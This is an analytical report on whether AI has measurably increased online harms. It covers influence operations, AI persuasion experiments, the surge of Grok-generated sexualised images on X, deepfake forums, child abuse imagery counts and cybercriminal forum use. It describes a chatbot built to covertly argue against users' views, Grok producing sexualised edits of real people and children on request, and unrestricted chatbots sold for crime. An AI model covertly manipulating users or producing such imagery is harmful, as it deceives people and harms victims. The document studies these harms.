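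Analysts could make the same comparison within one country, where banks and reporting rules are the same for everyone. In November 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were posing as American health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States. If the FBI's complaint form recorded the language of each scam, analysts could compare losses from scams in Chinese, Vietnamese or Korean with losses from scams in English. They would still need to know whether the offenders were native speakers, since AI adds little to a scam in the offender's own language.

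## Influence operations before and after they adopted AI

Covert influence operations produce no complaints to count, because people who read the propaganda may never learn who wrote it, whereas fraud victims usually find out that they have lost money. The known operations are those that investigators happened to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit status reports on covert campaigns against the government's critics. The reports pointed to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and many earlier campaigns. OpenAI might not have learned of this activity if the user had edited the reports without ChatGPT.

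Totals also depend on what companies decide to remove and report. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, sampled posts by Operation Overload, a Russian-aligned campaign that impersonates news organisations. According to its report *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), X removed 73% of the sampled posts in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 20% in the first. Even if the campaign had posted equally often in both quarters, a count of removals would have more than tripled. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covers two quarters in one edition and puts fraud ahead of influence operations, so the number of operations per report can't be compared consistently over time either. OpenAI can ban only the operations that use its own models, so the AI share of its cases is always 100%, and its total would fall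 if propagandists switched to models they run themselves.

Following a single operation across the date it adopted AI avoids most of these problems, because investigators have to find it only once.

### A Russian-linked site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. The website posed as an American news outlet to spread invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. To make the site look genuine, its operators surrounded the invented stories with articles stolen from real outlets.

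The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November of that year, more than 90 a day.

The adoption date comes from the wording of the site's articles. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles word for word, at most replacing the name of the original outlet. From that day, searches for phrases from its articles found no matches, although the facts, quotations and pictures still came from stories published elsewhere on the same day. One article from the first day contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Because the date does not depend on an upturn in output, the ordinary test for a known date applies.

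After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. The increase was statistically significant in a regression on the weekly counts.

The increase seems to have come from AI giving the operators more material to use. They had mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit and RT, which already had the slant they wanted. Copying requires no writing, so faster writing can't explain the increase. With a language model, they could also rewrite Fox News articles with that slant and translate Russian state media into English. The model also scored articles for importance, which probably helped the operators choose which ones to use.

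Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that estimates what fraction p of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, although the paper calls the new figure almost twice as high. If the logarithms are natural, this is equivalent to going from 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to 1.6 (e^0.29 and e^0.45).

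This measures the mix of topics within each article, not the range across the site. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. A second analysis gives better evidence that coverage changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have raised both scores, but the increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Another possible explanation is that the new sources covered more crime.

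To test whether quality fell as output rose, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Respondents rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website. Both sets of articles increased agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to +0.05, so a large change is unlikely. However, the interval does not account for chance variation in which articles were chosen, and ten is a small sample from each period.

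The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison site. The operators may have hired people or received more money when they adopted AI, and the drop in output over the summer suggests that they were reorganising. The war in Gaza also gave every news site more to publish. If a similar site without AI had increased its output by 30% over the same months, the increase due to AI would be 1.85-fold (2.4 ÷ 1.3) instead of 2.4-fold. A sister site that still copied by hand would be the best comparison, but even an ordinary news aggregator would help remove the effect of the war. The data also end ten weeks after the switch, too soon to show whether the increase would last.

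AI probably increased the site's output, because the jump was large and began when the wording changed. But the extra articles were mostly background material. The study does not show that AI helped the operators invent more stories like the one about the yachts, or get more people to believe them.

### Counts of later campaigns

Soon after the BBC's report, near-identical sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities. The security company Recorded Future calls the network behind them CopyCop, and others call it Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identified at least 200 new websites but only marginal improvements in the network's methods. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from the network in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation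 networks*. These investigators counted different things (articles, websites and videos), so their figures can't be combined to show a trend over time.

RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Operation Overload produced 230 unique pieces of content from July 2023 to June 2024 and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. The monthly average rose 3.4-fold, from 19 to 65. The researchers said AI tools helped make most of the newer pieces.

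The search effort changed between reports, though. For the first report, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, more than 20 fact-checking organisations shared material the campaign had sent them. By the third report, CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech knew the campaign's habits and were following it on Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok. ISD's own search found only 135 pieces from January to March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts*. That is 45 a month, about 30% below CheckFirst's average. If two experienced teams can differ that much, a first investigation that relied on what fact-checkers passed on could have missed much more.

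A fairer count would include only emails to fact-checkers who took part in both investigations. It would show whether the campaign had become more active, but not whether AI was the reason, because Overload, unlike DC Weekly, has no known date when it began using AI.

### How many people the content reached

Propaganda has an effect only if people see it and change their minds:

effect = items published × real views per item × change in opinion per view

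RSN reports that Overload's content received millions of views. Many of those views may not have come from people. ISD found accounts on X that all reposted an item within the same minute, and TikTok accounts with more likes than views. On Bluesky, where ISD detected no bots, posts averaged less than one like.

Faster removal can also offset an increase in output. The share of sampled posts still on X fell from 80% in the first quarter of 2025 to 27% in the second, so the campaign would have had to post about three times as much to keep the same number online. ISD found that even the remaining posts drew no substantial engagement from real users, and it now advises journalists to cover the campaign only if that changes.

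OpenAI's cases are similar. One operation used ChatGPT to write comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, comments and shares. Another operation, linked to the Russian network Rybar, provides something close to a controlled comparison. Some of its AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concludes that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but ISD, which does not sell AI models, also found that more content did not bring Overload a real audience.

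The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI has made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. These are also gains in output, and they don't measure how an audience responds.

Measuring engagement on social media can miss the most successful items. A Russian operation in Africa had little impact on Facebook, but 53 articles appeared online under the name of its invented academic, Dr Manuel Godsin, many of them on African news sites. OpenAI placed this operation at the low end of category 4 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. One Storm-1516 post about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, drew at least 2.3 million views. If one invented story in 100 spreads widely, a network that goes from 100 stories to 240 would average 2.4 successes instead of one, even though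 the typical story still fails. An increase of that size would be very hard to detect in a handful of known cases.

### Elections since 2024

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the elections of 2024. At the end of that year, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Microsoft's Clint Watts, whose team had logged hundreds of uses of AI by Russia, Iran and China, said audiences had been "remarkably brilliant" at spotting deepfakes (The Washington Times, 2024).

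The tools have improved a lot since then, but the elections of 2025 and 2026 have not produced clear evidence of a larger effect. Overload spread false claims aggressively before Germany's election in February 2025 but made only minimal attempts in Poland and Romania that spring. It then concentrated on Moldova before its September election, but ISD found little genuine engagement there. In the United States, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with AI-written text conversations before the 2026 midterms. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

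Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasion seen in experiments does not carry over to the real world. That claim is too strong for small effects, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points and could not detect a one-point shift, let alone attribute it to AI. If a covert campaign moved a whole electorate by ten points, the shift would be much easier to detect.

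### Two experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how well AI could persuade people. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did.

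| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then received eight hours of coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, but this did not close the gap. When the AI was made to write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can provide, and short social media posts leave little room for that.

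In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

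Everyone in those experiments had agreed to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion has to fit into ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the test began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks:

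- One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- A control group used the normal chatbot.
- The third group also used the normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9). The covert effect was not significant on this yes-or-no measure, but a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small significant effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

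One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every group's chatbot, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even after adjusting for people who never received the message, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect only a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users still rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

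The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates the lasting difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Judging by how the effect faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, much of the 21 points would disappear within months.

The persuaders in the experiment also had an advantage that most influence operations lack, because they controlled a chatbot that people were already using. An outside operation has to find its audience first. At 13 points per conversation, moving an electorate's average opinion by one point would take conversations with about 8% of it, at a median of 14 minutes each. The effect that remained up to ten months later was 1.9 points per conversation, so a one-point shift that lasted that long would take conversations with more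 than half the electorate. AI makes millions of such conversations affordable, but it does not make people want to have them, and the campaigns that ISD and OpenAI describe struggle to get even a like. A step change is more likely in text-message campaigns like those in the midterms, and the number of voters who keep replying would be a better early sign of one than the number of messages or videos.

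## Non-consensual sexual imagery and sudden changes in access to tools

A clear break is more plausible for sexual imagery than for any other kind of online abuse, because AI has made it quick and easy to produce a convincing fake photograph. This used to take skill and time, whereas spammers could already write a text and send it to millions of people. Access to the tools also sometimes changes on a known day, when a company launches a feature, restricts it or closes a site.

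Sexual images of adults and of children need to be considered separately. Those of children are illegal in most countries, so hotlines and police can search for and count them. Whether an image of an adult is illegal usually depends on consent, which the image doesn't show. Most counts of fake images of adults therefore come from researchers who sample one website at a time.

### How an event study works

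An event study estimates the effect of an access shock separately for each day or week around it:

effect on day k = log(actual count on day k) − log(expected count on day k)

The expected count comes from the days before the shock or, better, from a control series. A segmented regression describes everything after the event with one jump and one slope. An event study lets the effect vary from day to day, so it can show a spike that fades or an effect that builds slowly.

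It also has two built-in checks. The estimated effects before the shock should be close to zero, because a rise that began earlier must have had another cause. The count should also fall again if the company later withdraws the tool. Suppose a site gets 100 fake images a day before a launch, 300 a day after it, and 120 a day once the company restricts the tool. The effect is 1.10 on the log scale after the launch and 0.18 after the restriction. The remaining 20% increase could come from people who found another tool, or from growth that would have happened anyway.

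### Grok on X

In December 2025 xAI let users of X edit images with Grok. Anyone could reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok posted the result in the same public thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making a fake and publishing it had previously been separate steps. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared an edited picture of himself.

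*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date. The daily average rose 14-fold, from about 35,000 to 490,000, an effect of 2.65 on the log scale.

Three groups estimated how many of these images were sexual:

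- Conger and colleagues had AI models classify 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is about 200,000 a day.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, which the CCDH scaled up to 3 million, or about 270,000 a day.
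- The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one 24-hour period in early January and found about 6,700 an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day.

Sampling error in the CCDH's 65% estimate is less than one percentage point, so the gap between 65% and 41% must come mainly from definitions. The CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

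The number of sexualised images increased whichever definition is used. Even if every image Grok posted in the nine days before 31 December had been sexualised, 200,000 a day would still be almost six times the earlier daily rate. However, these classifications are based only on how an image looked, so the number of non-consensual images is less certain.

It is also unclear how much of the jump came from access and how much from publicity, because Musk posted only days after the editing feature became available. X's head of product said that four days in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, so more people were using the site in general. Grok's text-only answers would be a useful control series. If they had doubled over the same days, general traffic would account for a doubling of the images, leaving a sevenfold rise to explain.

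### After the restrictions

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

The European nonprofit AI Forensics, which investigates online platforms, found in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. Its update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), reported that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the announcement on the 14th could have had much effect. Either the paywall had driven away the people making these requests, or X had begun filtering before it told the public. An analyst who assumed that the announcement caused the fall would date it too late and might also mistake its cause.

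From 19 February to 27 March, Fontana and colleagues studied what remained. Ten accounts visited Grok's public replies page at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, about two million in total. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 were still retrievable. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised edits of a real person that a user had explicitly requested. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of those still retrievable. The share falls to 2.94% if the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured are excluded.

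The true share may be somewhat higher. The study's accuracy figures imply that the model missed about one case in the 100 unflagged conversations the researchers checked. If it missed 1% of all unflagged conversations, the share would be 4.0%. The 1,436 conversations with missing images could also raise the share, since users or X may have deleted the worst images. If all 1,436 conversations were abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

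| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All Grok images on X | 35,000 a day |
| 25 December–1 January | Images showing minimal attire | 53% |
| 31 December–8 January | All Grok images on X | 490,000 a day |
| 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| 13–14 January | Images showing minimal attire | below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Confirmed sexualised edits of real people | about 3% of image conversations |

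The drop from 53% to below 10% is a like-for-like comparison, but the fall to 3% is not, because the later study used a much narrower definition. The total number of images also fell after 8 January. Sexualised images on X therefore rose and fell with access to the tool, which is the pattern expected in an event study if the tool was the cause. This is the best evidence that AI caused an increase in any kind of online abuse, but the spike lasted about two weeks. Nobody has published a daily count for the spring, so it is unknown whether the number returned to its level before December.

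A few users accounted for many of the remaining cases. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth. The daily share was usually in the low single digits but once rose slightly above 6%. With about 41 cases a day in the sample, chance alone would usually keep the share between 2% and 4%, so a few very active users could have caused the peak. CIR's *Grok'd* also found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January, when far more people were taking part.

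Some of the activity may have moved rather than stopped. The limits on X did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images. Those images are private until somebody shares them, so outside researchers cannot count them. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that filters had reduced the creation of such images of real people, as researchers told WIRED, but that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

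A collapse in new images can leave victims of earlier ones no better off, because the old images may stay online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

### Closing a forum and removing apps

MrDeepFakes was one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes. Conger and colleagues cite research finding that it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The site had grown after Reddit banned its deepfake community in 2018 and many members moved to MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

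MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, about a week after it became clear that the United States would pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested the combined effect on three other forums. Each has separate sections for deepfakes and for other kinds of pornography, which allowed them to build a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of the comparison sections, with weights chosen so that it follows the deepfake section closely before the event:

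effect in week t = deepfake posts in week t − (w1 × section 1 + w2 × section 2 + …)

If the deepfake section then has 150 posts in a week and the weighted average is 100, the estimated effect is 50 posts. Subtracting this average removes changes that affect the whole forum, such as membership growth.

People shared and requested more deepfakes on all three forums, and some forums gained new contributors. The closure and the new law therefore did not suppress activity on these forums. The obvious explanation is that people moved there from MrDeepFakes, but publicity about the law could also have attracted newcomers. Matching usernames across the sites would help distinguish between these explanations.

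The closure could have reduced the total number of public posts even if posting increased on other forums. Suppose MrDeepFakes had 1,000 new posts a month, and its closure raised the total on the other forums from 300 to 500. Public posts would have fallen from 1,300 to 500. The study also came too early to test the law's requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, which applied only from May 2026.

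Evidence on "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, is weaker still. Apple and Google removed dozens of them from their app stores after press coverage, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, and in August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. Counting visits only to the named sites would exaggerate the effect of these actions because it would miss replacements under new names. A better measure would be total visits and payments across old and new services, starting several months before each removal.

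### South Korea in 2024

In August 2024 South Korean journalists and students exposed Telegram groups that shared sexual deepfakes of classmates, teachers and other women and girls. The police began a special crackdown on 28 August. The National Police Agency's figures for sexual deepfake cases give these daily averages:

| Period | Recorded cases | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 0.5 |
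| January–July 2024 | 297 | 1.4 |
| 1–27 August 2024 | 148 | 5.5 |
| 28 August–25 September 2024 | 367 | 12.7 |
| 26 September–31 December 2024 | 390 | 4.0 |
| November 2024–October 2025 | 1,553 | 4.3 |

The annual total rose from 180 to 1,202, nearly sevenfold. Much of that rise must come from changes in reporting and recording. Reports jumped in late August, when victims were searching for their own pictures, schools were urging pupils to come forward and the police had just assigned more officers. Some reports in those weeks probably concerned images that were months or years old. In October a new law also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, so the police could record more kinds of offence.

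The scandal cannot explain the rise in the first seven months of the year, before the main wave of publicity, when cases were already arriving nearly three times as fast as in 2023. An earlier scandal at Seoul National University, which became public in May, may account for some of that rise, but an increase in offending is the more likely explanation for most of it.

After the peak, cases settled at about four a day instead of returning to 1.4. This looks like a lasting level shift in recorded cases, which could reflect more offending, a lasting change in victims' willingness to report, the wider law or all three. The police could separate these causes by counting cases according to when the image was made instead of when it was reported. If more offending caused the shift, images made in 2025 would far outnumber those made in 2023, after allowing for the longer time victims have had to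 discover the older ones.

The state support centre for victims of digital sex crimes recorded a similar rise, helping 1,384 people with faked or edited images in 2024, compared with 423 in 2023. Its total number of clients rose by only about 15%, so general growth in use of the centre explains little of the increase. But the scandal was about deepfakes, so it would have raised reports of them more than reports of anything else.

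### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF has the longest-running checked count of AI-made sexual images of children. It counts only files that trained staff have assessed, unlike the American CyberTipline, where Amazon's scans distorted the total. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 together. The IWF found 8,029 of these in 2025, which leaves 7,007 for 2024.

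| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| AI still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |
| Total | 7,007 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing such items | 193 | 491 | +154% |

Headlines about a 260-fold rise and a 14% rise therefore describe the same year. Videos increased by 3,430 and still images fell by about 2,400. The IWF says its analysts have seen creators shift from still images to videos, which would explain both changes, but it does not record this systematically.

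The number of still images then rose again. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) confirms that these figures exclude videos. The average per half-year was about 3,500 in 2024 and 2,300 in 2025, so the 2026 figure is nearly triple the 2025 average and 80% above the 2024 average.

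### Definitions and search effort

The IWF's figures for the same year do not always match. Its annual report gives 4,586 still images for 2025, 74 more than the October 2026 comparison. The IWF has not explained the difference, but it has little effect on the result, since the rise is 38% with the higher baseline and 40% with the lower one.

More importantly, the sources differ on the number of AI reports in 2024. heise online's *Watchdog* gives 245, up 380% on the year before, whereas the later annual report gives 193. The lower figure covers only realistic images, which British law treats like photographs. The higher one also includes drawings and other non-photographic images, which fall under a separate law. Comparing the 491 realistic reports of 2025 with 245 would therefore understate the rise, giving a doubling instead of the like-for-like increase of 154%.

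The unit of counting also affects the result. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that the hotline gives each file a digital fingerprint so that identical copies need no second assessment. Changing a single pixel creates a new fingerprint, so 500 slightly different versions of an image posted by one person can count as 500 items, while one video watched by thousands of people counts once. Euronews (2026) reports that a few well-known creators make the more sophisticated material, and that one received more than 3,000 thank-you messages for a single video.

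Where analysts look can change the total just as much. In 2023 the IWF examined a month of posts on one dark-web forum and confirmed 2,562 realistic AI images, more than a third of the number it found everywhere in 2024. The total could appear to surge if analysts studied such a forum for another month, or fall if they looked elsewhere. The hotline has only 17 analysts to search for images and handle public reports, and 14 assessors to classify images. IWF (2026) warns against reading its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

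Changes in search effort could plausibly explain the ups and downs in still images, but not most of the rise in videos. The Japan Times reports two AI videos for the first half of 2024 and 1,286 for the first half of 2025. Combined with the annual totals, these figures give half-yearly counts of 2, 11, 1,286 and 2,157. The count rose more than a hundredfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the hotline's search effort did not grow by that much. The hotline may have missed some AI videos in 2024, because convincing face-swaps already existed. But several video models that people can download and run themselves also appeared in 2025, and the IWF says that offenders started using them immediately.

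The production of AI videos of child sexual abuse very probably really did jump in early 2025. The size of the jump is much less certain, because even a small increase from a baseline of 11 videos is large in percentage terms, and one newly discovered source could have supplied hundreds of files.

The break in AI production is not visible in the total amount of abuse material. AI accounted for 5.4% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025 and 1% of the still images. The total number of reports it confirmed as abuse rose by 7%, to 311,610. AI material still does harm despite its small share, since creators often use pictures of real children. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* also found that AI videos were more likely than others to fall into the most severe legal category.

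### What victims report

File counts do not measure how many people are affected, because one victim may appear in hundreds of images. Data from Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, give a better indication. The service lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves and have them blocked. Since 2025, they have been able to say that they believe an image is fake.

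IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026, so the half-yearly rate roughly doubled. Reports of imagery that analysts confirmed was illegal rose slightly faster, from 221 in all of 2025 to 268 in the first half of 2026. The question was new in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children and staff getting used to it. "Fake" also includes ordinary photo editing, and the label records what the child believed.

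The same service provides a control series. It handled 397 cases of sexual extortion in 2025, which happens to be the same number as the reports of fakes. By the middle of 2026, extortion reports had also passed their total for the previous year, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. So their half-yearly rate at least doubled too:

ln(420 ÷ 198.5) − ln(397 ÷ 198.5) = 0.749 − 0.693 = 0.06

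Reports of fakes rose by at most about 6% relative to reports of extortion. Growing awareness of Report Remove could explain nearly all of the increase in both. The comparison is imperfect, because extortionists sometimes use fake images and one report can belong to both categories. If AI also caused more extortion, this comparison would hide part of its effect. Even so, the doubling in reports is not good evidence of a break in the number of child victims.

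Victim surveys could settle this if researchers repeated them with the same questions, but the best-known ones took place only once. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. In a 2025 report by Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit, 6% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 said someone had made deepfake nudes of them. Comparing these figures can't reveal a trend, because the surveys covered different age groups and countries and asked different questions.

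A second survey the size of Umbach's could detect a rise from 2.2% to about 2.5%. In a single country with 1,600 respondents, the rate would have to reach about 3.3% for the survey to detect a rise. The question should cover only the past year, since a lifetime total keeps growing even if new cases fall. Surveys will miss people who never learn that a fake of them exists. The number of victims has probably risen, given how much easier the images are to make and what South Korean police and counsellors recorded before and after the scandal. Without repeated surveys, nobody can say whether the rise was a step change or how large it was.

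## What offenders' forums show about adoption

If AI caused a break in online abuse, other changes should have appeared before losses and victim numbers rose: offenders taking up the tools, newcomers who previously lacked the skills, lower prices for work that AI can do, and new ways of making money. These signs help to test whether AI was the cause, which loss figures alone can't do. If losses jumped but hardly any offenders had started using AI, something else caused the jump. If most offenders had adopted it and losses stayed on trend, AI may simply have replaced older tools.

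Many offenders discuss their work on internet forums, where they also sell each other software, stolen data and services. Researchers have been saving these discussions for years.

### Three years of discussion about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched for terms such as "GPT", "generative" and "prompt" in CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. A topic model, which groups texts with similar content, sorted them into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. No AI topic had more than 100 new threads in any month, but these counts are too low because the model left many threads unassigned, including 44% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

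The researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The threads picked by the model were mostly about programming and would have been misleading on their own, because the other samples showed that different uses were far more common.

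Offenders had mainly adopted AI in businesses that already depended on volume. They used it to fill ad-funded websites with text, to run social media bots, and to carry on romance scams and paid sexual chats under false identities. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week. AI had also reduced some users' income. Google's AI summaries were drawing visitors away from their websites, and some romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead. These users were trying to offset a lower return on each item by producing more content, so a rise in volume need not mean a rise in profit.

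AI gave novices little help because they could already get ready-made scripts, and those who couldn't program had trouble correcting its mistakes. Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted a lot of discussion but few reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. The market for such products also looks small. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three forums and confirmed that 32 of them involved language models without safeguards.

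Experienced programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability. They conclude that AI has intensified existing practices rather than caused a "rupture".

They also suggest using prices to measure how well safeguards work. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a fake nude, which suggests customers could not easily make one themselves. A monthly record of such prices would have been a useful check on the Grok episode, since few people would pay for an image that a public tool makes for free.

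### Wider use in 2026, but little extra money

Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In one typical thread, people described supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

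This part of the study has a weaker sample. A language model had picked 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, using the method that had proved misleading earlier, so the sample was bound to contain a lot of coding. A separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the increase is probably real, but its size relative to other uses of AI is uncertain.

The number of matching threads may itself show a step change. It grew from 97,895 in the original sample to 175,290 in the extended one. If all the additional threads were posted after the original sample ended, the monthly average rose from about 2,600 to 11,000. But the archive may also have added forums or older threads. Counting threads in the same forums throughout would show how much of the increase is real.

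Forum members also reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarcer. If AI had only made sellers faster, prices would have fallen but the number of jobs should have risen. A fall in both fits better with customers using AI to write their own code. Legitimate freelancers had the same complaint, so the falling prices reflect changes across the software industry as well as in crime. Whatever the cause, code has become cheaper for offenders, but the need to write code had seldom held them back.

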